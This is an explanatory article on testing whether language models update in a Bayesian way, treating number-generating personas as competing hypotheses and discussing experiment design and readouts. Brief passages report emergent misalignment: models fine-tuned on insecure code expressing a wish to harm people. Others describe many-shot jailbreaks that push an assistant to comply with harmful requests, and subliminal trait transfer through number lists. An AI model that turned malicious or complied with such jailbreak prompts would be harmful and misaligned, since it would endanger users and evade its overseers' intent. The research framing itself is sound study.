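# Testing whether language models reason in a Bayesian way, using personas as competing hypotheses

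## Bayesian updating and what it would mean in a language model

Bayesian updating means revising probabilities using Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Whether language models update in a Bayesian way is an open question, and some experiments test this using personas. A persona is a named character or source, with a characteristic way of producing outputs, that the model may treat as the author of the text it is given. The experimenter shows the model data that more than one persona could have produced, then checks whether the model's probabilities for the personas, and for the next item of data, change by as much as Bayes' rule requires.

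### Bayes' rule, odds and prediction

Suppose a cloth bag holds 100 poker chips. It is either a red bag, with 70 red chips and 30 blue, or a blue bag, with the proportions reversed, and a coin toss decided which. Someone draws a chip, looks at it and puts it back. Before the draw each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, its *prior*. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the draw:

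$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $D$ is the datum, and $P(D)$ is the probability of the datum averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If the chip is red, the posterior probability of the red bag is 0.7 × 0.5 divided by (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.7.

With only two hypotheses it is easier to work in odds. Writing the rule once for each hypothesis and dividing one line by the other gets rid of $P(D)$:

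$$\frac{P(H_A \mid D)}{P(H_B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_A)}{P(D \mid H_B)} \times \frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_B)}$$

The middle term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the red bag, and a blue chip has a ratio of 3/7. The posterior odds after one draw serve as the prior odds for the next, so the ratios from successive draws multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each red chip adds 0.37 to the log odds (in base 10) and each blue chip subtracts 0.37, so three reds and a blue give the same posterior odds as two reds alone.

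The order of the evidence makes no difference, as Edwards (1966) pointed out in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, and an observer can discard a datum after processing it. Both depend on the pieces of evidence being independent given the hypothesis. Edwards's counterexample is a murder inquiry in which the suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Together the two facts count for more than the sum of their separate weights, because left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left. In such a case, the weight of the second fact has to take the first into account.

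Often the quantity of interest is the next observation and not the hypothesis. The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next output, averaged over the hypotheses with their posteriors as weights:

$$P(x_{\text{next}} \mid D) = \sum_i P(x_{\text{next}} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i \mid D)$$

| Red chips minus blue chips so far | Log odds for the red bag | Posterior of the red bag | Probability that the next chip is red |
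|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 0.999 | 0.70 |

The last two columns quickly diverge. The posterior probability of the red bag approaches 1, but the prediction levels off at 0.70 because 30 percent of the chips in that bag are blue. Someone who is correctly sure of the red bag would therefore be wrong to say that the next chip is almost certainly red.

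### Why a text predictor might update

A language model first learns, in *pre-training*, to predict the continuations of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Many kinds of people wrote that text, and what comes next depends heavily on who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which nobody could continue well without some model of Obama. Suppose an opening paragraph might be by a chemist or a satirist. The best forecast of the next word is a blend of what each would write, with weights that shift as more of the text comes in. This blend is the posterior predictive, with authors in place of bags. Engineers don't have to program it in, because training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and on text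 from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest average penalty is the one that outputs the posterior predictive. Real models may fall well short of that ideal predictor.

Xie, Liang and colleagues made the argument precise in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues propose that biographies in the training text tend to run from name to nationality to occupation, so the model has learned to infer a hidden "concept" that a whole document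 shares, and it also infers one from the prompt.

In the mathematical version, each document has a randomly drawn hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. The proof assumes that the language model fits this mixture perfectly, so its output probabilities are a posterior predictive over concepts. It then adds up the log odds across examples. For each wrong concept, the average log-likelihood ratio against the right one converges to a negative number, so the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Prompts complicate this because they do not look like pre-training documents. For example, no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The result holds if each example carries more information about the concept than these unnatural joins destroy.

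Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic data of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the effect depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. The models were sensitive to the order of the examples. This may be compatible with Bayesian updating, although it looks un-Bayesian, because consecutive examples are not strictly independent under a hidden Markov model. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, which a theory that considers only the pre-training distribution cannot explain. Wu (2026) notes in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the theoretical result is about an ideal predictor under stated conditions, and that no theorem covers arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

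The current persona version is the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, who do not claim the underlying idea is new and trace it to several writers from 2022 onwards. It concerns *post-training*, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *The persona selection model* proposes that pre-training leaves a model with a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant character is like. Each training episode pairs an input with a response and serves as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the response gain weight and those that predicted the opposite lose it, leaving a posterior over Assistant personas.

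The main support comes from odd cases of generalisation. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests go on to express a wish to harm people. This fits Bayesian updating, because an author who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. The broad misbehaviour does not appear if the prompts in the same training data openly ask for insecure code. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both comply with such a request, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

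These cases are mostly evidence about the direction of a shift. Bayes' rule also fixes its size, but a model that moved twice as far towards the malicious persona, or half as far, would fit the account about equally well. In *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the essay, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident about how much the account leaves out and whether it will continue to hold.

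### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

A language model can get evidence from its prompt or from its training. Text in the prompt changes the model's internal activity but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so it has no effect on the next conversation. Training examples change the weights through small, lasting adjustments that make the desired response more probable. Further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples is called *fine-tuning*. The persona selection model treats the insecure code as evidence from training and certain jailbreaks as evidence from the prompt. In these jailbreaks, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests, which the persona selection model treats as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

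An ideal Bayesian would reach the same conclusions whether evidence came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. For a language model, the case for Bayesian updating is much stronger for the prompt. Xie and colleagues' argument applies to prompting, because the learned distribution stays fixed and the model conditions on it. No comparable argument exists for fine-tuning, and Wu warns that close agreement between a trained model and Bayesian predictions does not make gradient training itself a Bayesian update over the weights. Fine-tuning twice on the same fifty examples changes the weights twice, whereas Bayes' rule counts each example once. The size of each change also depends on the learning rate, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

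There is some evidence that prompts and training data act on the same patterns inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which both shift the same "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. This makes it reasonable to describe fine-tuning as a kind of conditioning, but it doesn't show that the model updates by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

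Experiments can also supply part of the evidence through each route. Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this in training. The model inferred a behaviour from a name, whereas a test of Bayesian updating needs it to infer from behaviour which persona probably produced it.

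### Three claims behind the word "Bayesian"

People who call a language model Bayesian may mean that its outputs match those of a Bayesian reasoner, that it internally represents a posterior and updates it, or that it can apply Bayes' rule in writing when asked. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

It is easiest to test whether a model's outputs match those of Bayesian updating. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar and colleagues (2024) found that high-capacity transformers (the standard architecture of language models) mimic the Bayesian predictor on problems where it can be calculated, though they depart from it when they generalise to kinds of function absent from pre-training. Such a match does not establish the mechanism, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice, and a rule of thumb can agree with Bayes' rule over the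 range an experimenter happened to try.

Testing whether a model holds a posterior internally requires examining its internal activity. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports on transformers trained on the output of a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal observer of that process would keep updating its probabilities over the hidden states, and those probabilities form a fractal when plotted together. A linear projection of the network's internal activity closely resembled this fractal. This is striking evidence, but the networks were trained for the experiment, on a process the researchers could describe exactly.

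*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests the claims separately in a larger model, Gemma-2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences and is then shown which flight the user wanted. One copy of the model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the users' true choices. The Bayes-trained copy agreed with the ideal assistant on 84 percent of recommendations and the other copy on 69 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Probes, which are simple statistical models fitted to the internal activity, could recover approximate priors and posteriors from the middle layers of both copies.

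A model could have a belief without fully using it in its choices. The probes' accuracy in recovering a model's beliefs did not predict how close its choices came to the Bayesian ones. When Tsvilodub and colleagues injected a different prior into the Bayes-trained copy, its recommendations only partly changed to match. The original model scored near chance before either kind of fine-tuning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can produce Bayesian behaviour than that language models have it without such training.

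When asked about the red bag and the blue bag, a capable current model can write down the likelihood ratio, multiply it by the prior odds and report the posterior. This shows that the model knows Bayes' theorem, which appears in many textbooks, but it may still not shift its predictions by the right amount when it continues a text that doesn't mention probability. Similarly, people can learn the formula in class and still misjudge the odds by eye.

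### From poker chips to personas

The poker chips come from the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose work in the 1960s started the experimental study of how people update. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) includes an early version, in which five students each watched 24 sequences of 20 draws and gave their probabilities for the two kinds of bag after every chip. Their probabilities moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. With a 70–30 bag, they gave the answers Bayes' rule would give for a bag between 50–50 and 60–40. On tasks where the correct posterior was above 0.999, people typically said 0.80 to 0.90. Edwards called this *conservatism* and found that people act roughly as if they raise every likelihood ratio to a power less than one.

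How the subjects answered also affected the results. In a follow-up with 15 students, one group spread 100 washers over two pegs, another stated odds aloud, and a third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The groups behaved as if the 70–30 bag were 55–45, 56–44 and 57–43 respectively. Phillips and Edwards (1966) likewise found estimates closest to Bayes' rule when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale, in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, the journal paper that later work usually cites. So part of the apparent error came from the *readout*, the procedure that turns a response into a number taken as a belief.

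The follow-up also shows that people's answers can rise and fall with the evidence even when they aren't judging which of the two bags the chips came from. In its 60–40 condition, seven of the ten students who answered in odds reported the ratio of red chips to blue chips seen so far. After twelve reds and eight blues, that ratio is 1.5 to 1, while Bayes' rule gives about 5 to 1.

Later experiments have also found conservatism. Benjamin (2019) reviewed them in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* and concluded that people generally give too little weight both to new signals and to their priors. The results for language models are less consistent. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a set of tests inspired by the bookbag task on seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now well behind the frontier. In a test with a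 biased coin, the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, as those of Edwards's students had, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The proposal to use personas that generate numbers came out of a forum discussion. *Cross-context abduction* (Imran, November 2024) described fine-tuning models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then checking whether the models identified with the chatbot whose behaviour they had seen. That work led to a paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025). In the comments on the 2024 post, a reader asked whether the models also lowered their belief in competing explanations. Imran answered that they did, and that identification with Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, fell when the evidence pointed to a different one.

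The reader objected that this was closer to deduction, since answers in English contradict Pangolin's description. A harder case would use two personas that could both have produced the data, such as one that picks numbers from 1 to 6 and one that picks from 1 to 4. A long run of numbers no higher than 4 should then make the narrower persona steadily more probable without ruling out the wider one. Imran called this a natural next step. The reader was less sure it would be interesting, because a Bayesian treats a hypothesis with a small enough posterior as practically impossible, so the two kinds of test should give similar results. But the reader thought it might still be "a good indicator of whether models do reason in a Bayesian way".

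## Designing personas with overlapping outputs

In the forum proposal, persona A picks numbers uniformly from 1 to 6 and persona B from 1 to 4. Each number from 1 to 4 has probability 1/6 under A and 1/4 under B, so drawing one multiplies the odds for B by 1.5. From even priors, B's posterior is 0.60 after one such draw, 0.77 after three, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. It never reaches 1 because A can also produce a run without a 5 or a 6, and does so in about one of every 58 runs of ten draws.

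Psychologists call this effect the *size principle*. A hypothesis that covers fewer outcomes gives each of them a higher probability, so data that fit both a narrow and a wide hypothesis favour the narrow one. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that if a concept covers $|h|$ numbers and each example is drawn uniformly from it, $n$ examples have a likelihood of $1/|h|^n$. The paper applies this rule to the "number game", in which a program outputs numbers up to 100 and the subject judges which others it would output. That range contains seven powers of two and fifty even numbers, so the examples 2, 16 and 4 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. The Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) also includes intervals such as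 20–30 as hypotheses, and personas A and B amount to two such intervals, one inside the other.

The size principle depends on how the examples arose. If an experimenter had chosen numbers that fit both personas, a low number would favour neither, so the prompt has to make clear that one persona produced them all. Describing both personas also helps. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, now old, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models showed no strong evidence of the size principle when they were given only the numbers and a yes-or-no question. The effect began to appear once the prompt listed the properties of each number or led the models to reason about them, and GPT-4o then came close to human answers. A model that fails the persona test might likewise be updating badly, or it might never have considered the two personas.

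### When one number settles the matter

Persona B never produces a 5 or a 6, so a single 5 or 6 reduces the odds for B to zero, whatever they were before, and no later run of low numbers can raise them. A model can get this step right by deducing that B is ruled out, without weighing any evidence. It would reach the same zero whether it had updated twice as far as it should on the earlier low numbers or had ignored them, so only the low numbers test graded belief.

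Decisive evidence also makes the results hard to analyse. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, then revealed that one of the two people had recently performed surgery. In 99 to 100 percent of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0, which made the likelihood ratio infinite. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 1. The models' answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule, but almost any rule that uses the evidence would have given similar answers.

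The reader who proposed the two personas doubted that the distinction matters much, because a tiny posterior probability has much the same effect as impossibility. Imran replied that accurate inference from the available evidence seems important for a model's capabilities, including those relevant to alignment.

The reader's argument correctly describes where a Bayesian ends up, but it assumes that the model is Bayesian, which is what we are testing. It also leaves out the part of the run where models would differ. After three low numbers the correct posterior is 0.77, but a model that gives 0.95 and one that gives 0.55 may both be near 1 by the thirtieth number. After ten low numbers, persona A's posterior is down to 0.017. A single 5 would then raise it to 1, which Bayesian updating could not do from a posterior of zero.

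### A version in which nothing is ruled out

With a small change to persona B, no single number can rule out either persona. B now gives each number from 1 to 4 with probability 0.225, and 5 and 6 with probability 0.05 each, while A stays uniform. The likelihood ratio of B to A is then 0.225 ÷ (1/6), or 1.35, for each number from 1 to 4, and 0.05 ÷ (1/6), or 0.3, for a 5 or a 6.

| Numbers seen | Posterior of B, original version | Posterior of B, softened version |
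|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 low | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 low | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 5 low | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 10 low | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10 low and one 5 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 10 low, one 5 and one 6 | 0 | 0.64 |

In the softened version, every number can be used to test graded belief, including the high ones. A model that treats "B rarely goes above 4" as a strict rule will drop the probability of B to nearly zero at the first 5, when it should only fall from 0.95 to 0.86. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the correct final probability, so the experimenter can put the 5 first, last or in the middle and check whether the model's final answer stays the same.

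The softened persona needs a more complicated description. A phrase like "picks a number from 1 to 4" is no longer enough, because the prompt has to include the persona's probabilities. If the prompt describes B only as usually picking low numbers, the model has to estimate how often "usually" is, and the experimenter can no longer calculate the right answer.

### Choosing the number of draws

How many numbers the model should see depends on how much evidence each one gives on average. We can measure this evidence in *nats*, the unit of log odds for natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72. (One unit of log odds in base 10 is about 2.30 nats.) In the softened version, a low number gives 0.30 nats of evidence for B, and a high number gives 1.20 nats for A.

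If B is producing the numbers, nine in ten are low, and the average evidence for B per draw is

$$0.9 \ln 1.35 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats.}$$

If A is producing them, only two in three are low, and the average evidence for A is

$$-\left(\tfrac{2}{3} \ln 1.35 + \tfrac{1}{3} \ln 0.3\right) \approx 0.20 \text{ nats.}$$

These averages are called Kullback–Leibler divergences. Moving from even odds to a 95 percent probability requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes ln 19, or 2.94 nats, of evidence. Dividing 2.94 by each average gives roughly 20 draws when B is the source and 15 when A is. In the original version, eight low numbers are enough to reach 95 percent for B. When A is the source, a 5 or a 6 ends more than half of the runs within two draws.

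Individual runs vary widely around these averages. In 20 draws from B, the expected number of high numbers is two, and with exactly two the posterior for B is 0.95. With three it is only 0.82, and with four it is just under 0.50. About a third of runs contain three or more high numbers, which would leave even a perfect Bayesian short of 95 percent. In about 13 percent of runs, a perfect Bayesian would favour the wrong persona, at least slightly. A model that does not favour B after such a run may be updating correctly, so the experimenter should compare the model with the posterior for the numbers it was given, and should use many runs. With 40 draws, a perfect Bayesian reaches 95 percent in about nine runs out of ten.

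Longer runs also have a drawback, because the posterior gets so close to 1 that a model which updates too strongly looks the same as one which updates correctly. The test is useful while the correct posterior is still well away from 0 and 1, and this period lasts longer when the personas overlap more. If B gave 5 and 6 with probability 0.10 each instead of 0.05, and each low number with probability 0.20, reaching 95 percent would take about 67 draws on average.

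*BayesBench* includes a film-rating task in which the model has to work out which of four types of viewer is giving the ratings. Samanta and colleagues fitted the types to real ratings, and exact Bayesian inference identifies the right type 82 percent of the time after 20 ratings, compared with 25 percent by chance. They subtracted each viewer's average rating before forming the types, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by how generous they were without learning about their tastes.

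### Telling the model the priors and the rules

The prompt can state the two generators, the probability that each persona was chosen, and the fact that the draws are independent. The correct posterior can then be calculated exactly, and the experimenter can vary the prior while keeping the numbers the same. After three low numbers in the softened version, stated priors for B of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 should give posteriors of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.88. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied the prior in this way for intensive-care patients. With the patient's current data fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate shown to the model from 10 to 90 percent raised its new estimate by 26 points. It is hard to say how large that shift should have been because, unlike with number generators, there is no exact answer for a real patient.

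But a fully stated problem may be too easy. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on a hidden yes-or-no fact. The models received a prior of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, six reports that were each right 65 percent of the time, and the full rule that generated the reports. With the reports grouped by source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases. With the reports ungrouped, GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, moved only about 28 percent as far in log odds as the reports warranted. Only the two stronger models could reason before answering, so part of the gap may come from their ability to work through the calculation. By contrast, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

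Near-perfect scores on a fully stated problem show only that a model can apply Bayes' rule when asked. To test how it updates when nobody mentions probability, the experimenter has to leave the prior unstated and measure it by asking the model which persona is speaking before showing it any numbers. The test then measures the change from that prior. A prior near 0 or 1 is no use because, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, supporting evidence cannot raise a prior already reported as 100 percent.

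The generators can be left unstated only if the model has learned them another way, such as from earlier examples labeled with the persona's name. Partial descriptions are risky. Samanta and colleagues told the models each type's average rating for every film, but their Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings. They therefore treat the reference as an upper bound, and some of the gap between it and the models comes from this missing information rather than from the models' reasoning.

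### Names and extra personas

A model may favour one name over another before it sees any evidence, and swapping the names between the generators can separate this preference from the effect of the numbers. Call the names Tovin and Marrel. The experimenter runs the same numbers twice, once with Tovin as the narrow persona and once with Marrel. If the preference for a name works like a prior, it adds a fixed amount $b$ to Tovin's log odds both times, while the evidence $e$ changes sign:

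$$s_1 = b + e, \qquad s_2 = b - e, \qquad e = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}$$

Suppose that after five low numbers in the softened version, the model gives Tovin 0.90 when Tovin is the narrow persona and 0.30 when Marrel is. The log odds for Tovin are 2.20 and −0.85, so the evidence moved the model by 1.52 nats and the name Tovin moved it by 0.67. The correct update for five low numbers is 1.50 nats, so this model updates almost perfectly but starts out preferring Tovin by about two to one. Either run alone would have made its handling of the evidence look biased.

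Samanta and colleagues use a similar method for the letters in multiple-choice questions, moving each option through every position and averaging the probabilities. They prove that this cancels any letter preference that adds a fixed amount to the probability. Log odds are the safer scale for names, because a preference can't keep adding a fixed amount to probabilities near 0 or 1 without pushing them out of range.

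Invented names also help because a model may already associate a famous gambler or mathematician with particular ways of picking numbers, and these would compete with the generator in the prompt. Familiar material does not always distort results. In the film task, Samanta and colleagues found consistent results whether they used real titles or labels such as "Item 14". But invented personas change what the experiment tests. The argument that pre-training should produce Bayesian updating concerns the kinds of author in a model's training text, which did not include Tovin. An experiment with Tovin tests whether a model can use a description it has just read, or one it learned in fine-tuning, as with Imran's chatbots such as Pangolin. Familiar characters are closer to what the persona selection model describes, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of their outputs.

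If the model can choose only between personas A and B, anything that lowers its probability for A must raise its probability for B, even if it has lost confidence in both. For example, either persona could produce ten 3s in a row, and in the softened version this result favours B by 20 to 1. But both personas would produce it extremely rarely, while a source that always writes 3 would produce it every time. Even with a prior of one in a million, such a source would end up nearly six times as probable as A and B together. A reasonable model might therefore answer "neither", and the experimenter should allow for this.

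Adding "none of these" as an answer solves that problem, but the option has no generator, so the correct posterior cannot be calculated unless the experimenter assigns the option a likelihood. A third persona with a stated generator keeps the calculation exact. One useful choice is a persona with a new name and the same generator as A, because the odds between the two should stay at their prior value whatever numbers are observed.

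### Numbers or natural text

A program should draw the numbers, because language models asked for random numbers strongly favor some over others. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models give to each integer when the prompt asks for a random one. For the range 1 to 5, 3 was the most likely answer in 30 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The typical tuned model gave 1 or 5 less than a thousandth as often as it gave each of 2, 3 and 4 on average. Ansari did not test the range 1 to 6, but a model playing persona A would probably produce very few 6s. Its numbers would then look more like those of persona B, and the likelihood ratio of 1.35 would be wrong.

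The same habits could affect a model that is only reading the numbers. If the prompt says that Tovin "picks random numbers from 1 to 6", the model may predict the numbers that a person or a chatbot would pick. Describing Tovin as someone who rolls a fair six-sided die removes the ambiguity. The narrow persona in the original version can roll a four-sided die.

Numbers written by a model can also carry information that the experimenter did not intend. In *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through outputs unrelated to the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and then generates lists of integers from 0 to 99. A "student" model fine-tuned on these lists often becomes more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour. The lists are in effect the outputs of overlapping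 personas, since a teacher that preferred another colour could have written any of them.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then replaced every number with an independent draw from that distribution. In one run, the redrawn lists had about 92 percent of the effect of the real lists, both measured against control lists. This suggests that an experimenter can measure how a model's character picks numbers and have a program draw from the measured distribution, which gives a more natural persona whose likelihoods are still known.

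Nobody can write down the likelihoods for ordinary prose, so they have to be estimated or assumed. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) shows one way to estimate how different personas' answers are. It uses 17 personas modelled on members of the committee that sets US interest rates, each answering the same 30 questions about monetary policy. A simple classifier then predicts which persona wrote each answer, and a persona counts as identifiable if the classifier does better than chance (1 in 17). If such a classifier gave well-calibrated probabilities and had been trained on equal numbers of answers from each persona, the ratio of its probabilities for two personas would estimate the likelihood ratio. But it might miss cues that a language model picks up, and a model that updated correctly on those cues would then seem to overreact.

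*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead assumes a form for the likelihood, in which a persona's log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of answers that don't match it, and evidence grows as a power of the number of examples. The power law was chosen to fit how language models behaved in earlier studies. This is reasonable for describing a model's behaviour but unsuitable for judging whether the model updates correctly, because part of the standard comes from the behaviour being tested. Using numbers makes the task artificial, but it has the advantage that the standard is independent of the model.

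### Independent draws and empty evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the draws are independent once the persona is fixed. Shao and colleagues show how much this can matter with a test in which each source sends three reports and the experimenters set the correlation between the reports' errors. Three agreeing reports count as three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and only one if the reports always match. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. At a correlation of 0.6, it treated three of them as about 2.2 independent reports.

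For the number personas, the program should draw with replacement, and the prompt should specify that each number is independent of the last. Otherwise a model might assume that the persona avoids repeats or tends to alternate, and reasonably give some of the numbers less weight. Its updating would then look conservative, like that of Edwards's students, when it had only made a different assumption.

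Finally, the experiment needs a control in which the added evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, because longer prompts may shift a model's answers whatever they contain. For example, each persona could also name a colour with every number, choosing red or blue with equal probability. Another control is to give both names the same generator, so that no sequence of numbers can favour either. The softened version also has a built-in control. Four low numbers and one high number multiply the odds by 1.35⁴ × 0.3, or 0.996, so a block of these five in any order should barely change the posterior. Unlike the colours, this block tests whether the model weighs evidence for one persona against evidence for the other.

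Results from such controls vary. Zeng and Zhang found that neutral additions to a patient's record did not change the model's risk estimate and redundant ones changed it by 0.74 points on average, while signs of worsening raised it by 16 to 45 points. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant passages shifted models' confidence, but less when they came from a completely different field than when they came from the same one. A fair control for the number task should therefore look much like the real evidence, for example a block of five numbers rather than a paragraph about the weather.

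The control also has to come after the model has seen informative evidence. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people who had built up a belief from informative clues often went back to exactly 0.5 after an uninformative one. If a language model did the same, a control at the start of a run with even priors would not reveal this, because the model would already be at 0.5. After ten low numbers the correct posterior is 0.95, so a reset to 0.5 would be obvious.

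## Measuring which persona a model favours

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program can draw text from those probabilities. The experimenter needs a readout to turn the probabilities or the text into a posterior over personas. The choice of readout can change how Bayesian the answers look, as with Edwards's students. The examples below use the softened version of the number task, with Tovin as the narrow persona and Marrel as the wide one. After three low numbers, the correct posterior for Tovin is 0.71.

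| Readout | What it measures | Access needed | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the names | How likely the model is to write each name next | Token probabilities | Other words take most of the probability, and names differ in length |
| Multiple-choice probe | How likely the model is to write each option's letter | Token probabilities | The model may favour a letter whatever it stands for |
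| Repeated "who are you?" | How often the model names each persona | Text only | The model may give its likeliest answer every time |
| Stated percentage | The probability the model writes when asked for one | Text only | The number may be rounded, or come from a textbook calculation |
| Probability of the next output | What the model expects the source to produce | Token probabilities | The effect is small, and copying can imitate it |

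### Probabilities of names and letters

The most direct readout ends the prompt with a phrase such as "The person who wrote these numbers is" and looks up the probability of each name as the continuation. Many names take up more than one token, in which case the probabilities of the pieces multiply. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had to do this even for coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, because some models split "tails" into two tokens. Suppose a model gives "Tov" a probability of 0.030 and then "in" 0.90, and gives "Mar" 0.020 and then "rel" 0.60:

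$$P(\text{Tovin}) = 0.030 \times 0.90 = 0.027, \qquad P(\text{Marrel}) = 0.020 \times 0.60 = 0.012$$

The other 0.961 of the probability goes to continuations such as "probably" or "a". Gupta and colleagues *renormalise* by dividing the probability of each allowed answer by the total for all allowed answers, which here gives Tovin 0.027 ÷ 0.039, or 0.69. Comparing only the first piece of each answer would have given Tovin 0.60, because the probability of "Mar" also covers Martin and Maria.

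Some earlier work renormalised with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each value before dividing by the sum. Applied to probabilities, it goes badly wrong:

$$\frac{e^{0.027}}{e^{0.027} + e^{0.012}} = 0.504$$

Applying a softmax to the probabilities themselves makes unlikely options come out nearly equal, because $e^p$ is close to $1 + p$ when $p$ is small. Even a model that gave Tovin a probability of 1 would score only $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73, so a perfect Bayesian would look extremely conservative. A softmax of the *logarithms* of the probabilities avoids this problem, because exponentiating undoes the logarithm and leaves each probability divided by their sum.

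Renormalising also hides how little total probability the model gave the allowed answers. When that total is below 0.01, Samanta and colleagues' code returns an even split and a warning flag. An experimenter who missed the flag would think the model had gone back to even odds, so the total is worth recording with every reading.

Longer names may start at a disadvantage, since each extra token multiplies the name's probability by a number no greater than 1. *LBR* (2026) describes this bias in systems that recommend items by scoring their titles, and reports that the usual remedy, dividing the log probability by the length, can favour long titles instead. That remedy is even worse for measuring belief, because it also shrinks the updates. With two five-letter names, dividing by the number of letters would reduce an update of 1.50 nats to 0.30. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How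 to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that the scores remain true probabilities only without this adjustment. Picking names with the same number of tokens is safer.

A multiple-choice probe avoids the problem by listing "A = Tovin, B = Marrel" and comparing the probabilities of the two letters, but the model must be able to handle the format. Qian and colleagues compared ways of scoring 26 small models and three larger ones. They found that scoring the full answer texts worked better for the small models, while scoring the letters became competitive as model size increased.

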